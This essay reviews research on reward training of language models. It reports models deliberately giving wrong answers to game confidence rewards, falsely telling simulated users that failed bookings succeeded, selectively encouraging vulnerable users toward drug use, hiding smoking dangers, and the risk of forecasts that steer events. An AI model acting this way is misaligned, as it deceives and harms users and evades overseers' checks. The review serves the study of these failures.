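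Damani and colleagues predicted that unsafe rewards would teach models to give wrong answers on purpose, but according to Tan and colleagues, they did not show this happening in training on realistic questions. Tan and colleagues report that models trained with unsafe rewards can selectively give up accuracy, and that safe rewards were resistant to this problem. This is a small example of the steering incentive, since the model makes it easier to predict whether its answer is correct by making sure the answer is wrong.

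### Learning to please users

Accuracy scores require a known answer, which most requests for advice don't have. Companies can instead collect a thumbs up or thumbs down from users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (November 2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what a model might learn from such ratings. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already received safety training, on conversations with simulated users.

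Another language model played the users and supplied the ratings. In one setting, a booking tool failed, and the user couldn't see the failure and disliked hearing about it. The trained model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In another, users described temptations such as drug use and gave good ratings to replies that encouraged them, which the model learned to do within a few rounds of training.

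The researchers then made most users in the second setting reward sound advice. Even when only 2 per cent were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and gave harmful encouragement only to them. Being rare protects vulnerable users only if the model can't tell who they are. If such encouragement raised a vulnerable user's rating by 1 and lowered everyone else's by 1, a model that encouraged everyone would lose 0.96 on average, but one that encouraged only the vulnerable would gain 0.02.

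A third setting is closer to steering as the theory describes it. Users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and those who tried it had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the dangers, which greatly increased the share of users who went ahead. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic because it assumes that the harmful choice makes users happier with the chatbot. The result still shows that ordinary training can teach a language model to change a person's decision when that decision affects the model's reward.

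Mixing in safety training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it improved the model's results on safety tests. Using other models to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The manipulative models often did no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. The experiments used simulated users, so they don't measure how often real ratings would have these effects.

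### Asking for the rating after the outcome

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a partial fix for this problem. Customers who rate a shopping assistant at the end of a conversation are judging it by how they expect the purchase to turn out, and the assistant can inflate those expectations. Liang and colleagues therefore simulated the purchase and its result before asking for the rating.

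In their main experiment, the assistant could see the price and features of three products, while the customer had to rely on what it said. A larger model played the customer, simulated the result and chose the better of two conversations. The researchers measured the customer's true benefit separately:

- buying nothing counted as 0;
- buying a product that lacked a required feature counted as −1;
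- buying a suitable product counted as the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so paying $1,250 when $1,000 would have been enough counted as 0.8.

During training on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose but the true benefit fell below zero. Training on later ratings raised both. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three options had it. The assistant trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of them did, while the one trained on later ratings said that none did, which let the customer buy nothing and avoid a loss. The results had the same direction for restaurant recommendations and advice on choosing courses. Participants in an online study also made better choices with the assistant trained on later ratings and were more satisfied with it.

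The simulation can be imperfect. Its errors add noise to the ratings, but the assistant can't exploit them by exaggerating, because the simulated quality of the product doesn't depend on what the assistant said about it. Liang and colleagues narrowed the gap between satisfaction and benefit more when they revealed all the information to the customer than when they revealed only some. A customer who learns only that the television works, for instance, won't know that a cheaper one would have done as well.

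Using later ratings is a way of rewarding outcomes, so it has the same weakness when the outcome is measured wrongly. In Williams and colleagues' smoking example, the user enjoys the first cigarette and then gives a better rating, so waiting for that outcome would reward the bad advice. To avoid this, the rating would have to come after the harm appeared, or from someone who understood that it was coming.

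### A reward that never checked the result

Real outcomes can also be too expensive to use. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (Koyluoglu, October 2026) trained a small advisor to instruct a financial research agent by recommending one of four strategies for each question and adding guidance, such as which sources to use. The advisor first learned by imitating a teacher that had seen how the agent performed under all four strategies. On 220 test questions, the agent met 59.9 per cent of the essential criteria with this advice and 53.9 per cent without it.

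Koyluoglu then tried to improve the advisor with reinforcement learning. Each run of the agent took about four minutes and cost about a dollar, and one pass through the training data would have required more than 14,500 runs. Koyluoglu therefore based the reward on a comparison with the teacher's advice, without running the agent. The choice of strategy made up 40 per cent of the reward, with full credit for the strategy that had scored best on that question, none for the worst and partial credit for those in between.

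The average reward rose from 0.57 to 0.74, but the advisor came to recommend the same strategy, extracting figures from tables in company filings, for almost every question. That strategy alone earned 0.67 of the available credit for choosing a strategy. An advisor that can't tell which strategy suits a question does well under such a reward by naming one that is usually good. The advice affected the reward only through the comparison, so this isn't steering. The advice wasn't necessarily bad, since following that one strategy on every question, with no other guidance, met 57.9 per cent of the criteria.

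In a second run, the advisor received credit only for naming the exact best strategy. No strategy was best on more than 31 per cent of the questions, so repeating one answer no longer scored well. The advisor kept giving varied recommendations, which matched the teacher's more often on the training questions but not on new ones. The agent met 58.4 per cent of the criteria when it used the advisor's recommendations, slightly less than before the extra training, but the difference is too small to establish from a single evaluation. The reward rose in both runs, so a developer who looked only at the reward would have thought both had succeeded.

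### What a reward teaches

Training made a habit that increased its reward more common in Koyluoglu's advisor. This could happen without the advisor representing the reward or reasoning about how to raise it, so the experiment can be explained without assuming that the advisor wanted a higher reward.

An accuracy score also doesn't determine what a forecaster learns from it. Two models trained on resolved questions could learn different methods. The first reports what the evidence suggests will happen, while the second predicts how people would react to each possible forecast and reports the one with the best expected score. Forecasts can't change events that are already over, so both models give the same forecasts and receive the same rewards, and training can't distinguish between them. Once a newspaper publishes their forecasts, the first might give a bank a 0.1 chance of a run, while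 the second says a run is certain because publishing that forecast would cause one.

I think a language model trained on forecasting scores is more likely to ignore how readers will react than to predict it, though an accuracy score can't guarantee this. Predicting readers' reactions takes computation and never improves a score on resolved questions, so this training doesn't reinforce it. But a general language model may already have the ability from other training, such as learning to plan and carry out tasks.

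In these experiments, training on one kind of task changed behaviour on others. Damani and colleagues' model learned to state its confidence on HotpotQA and became better calibrated on other questions too, although its calibration error was 0.21 on those questions and 0.03 on HotpotQA. Liang and colleagues trained models only on shopping conversations and tested them on general questions about truthfulness, flattery and privacy. Models trained on immediate ratings did worse than the original model, while those trained on later ratings did better. A reward can therefore have good or bad effects in situations it never covered, and we can't tell which from its formula.

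Williams and colleagues looked for signs of deliberate manipulation by letting their models write out private reasoning. Some passages were consistent with it, but more often the reasoning was distorted to justify whatever training had rewarded. A model that reasons this way could mislead users without stating any plan to do so, which makes steering hard to detect by reading its reasoning.

### How steering could arise without a direct reward

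Hudson lists several ways a predictor could start to steer events even though its training never rewarded it for doing so, including search while the system is running. Damani and colleagues tested a harmless form of this search, in which their model wrote several answers and kept the one with the highest confidence. Accuracy rose with the number of answers, and a vote weighted by confidence was more accurate still. The method works because keeping an answer doesn't change which answer is correct. If a newspaper's system used it on published forecasts, which can affect events, keeping the forecast with the highest expected score would mean choosing the one that made events most predictable.

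Selecting between models could have the same effect, as it did for Krueger and colleagues' programs. A newspaper could cause it by keeping the version with the best live score, and customers could cause it unintentionally by moving to whichever service had been right most often. Choosing between models by their scores on old, resolved questions doesn't carry this risk, because none of the models could have affected the answers.

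The third possibility is that after deployment a model starts to act like the imagined forecaster that looks for the best expected score. Even if all its training questions were historical, a capable model could recognise that people will read its next forecast and act on it. Hudson also mentions that developers might one day build powerful models by methods other than the gradual adjustments used now. Arguments about what those adjustments reward would then no longer apply.

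These possibilities call for different precautions. A developer can avoid choosing models by their live scores and can forbid a system from searching for the forecast with the highest expected score. Neither rule prevents a model from generalizing badly, and a developer can't detect that problem by testing on resolved questions, because a model that generalizes badly behaves the same on them as one that generalizes well.

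A direct test would reward a language model for accurately forecasting outside events that its own forecasts could change. Turtel, Afifi, Damani and Tan and their colleagues did not do this. Tan and colleagues came close, but their model predicted whether its own answer was correct rather than an outside event. Williams and colleagues' models changed what simulated users did, but they gave advice instead of forecasts and received ratings instead of accuracy scores.

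Researchers could also test generalization by training a model only on resolved questions, then asking it about simulated banks whose depositors react in a known way to the forecasts they read. They would tell the model how depositors react and whether each forecast will be published. With the bank-run function used earlier, a model that reports its best estimate should answer about 0.08 if the forecast won't be published, and 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9 if it will. A model that seeks the best score should also answer about 0.08 for an unpublished forecast, but say that a run is certain if the forecast will be published.
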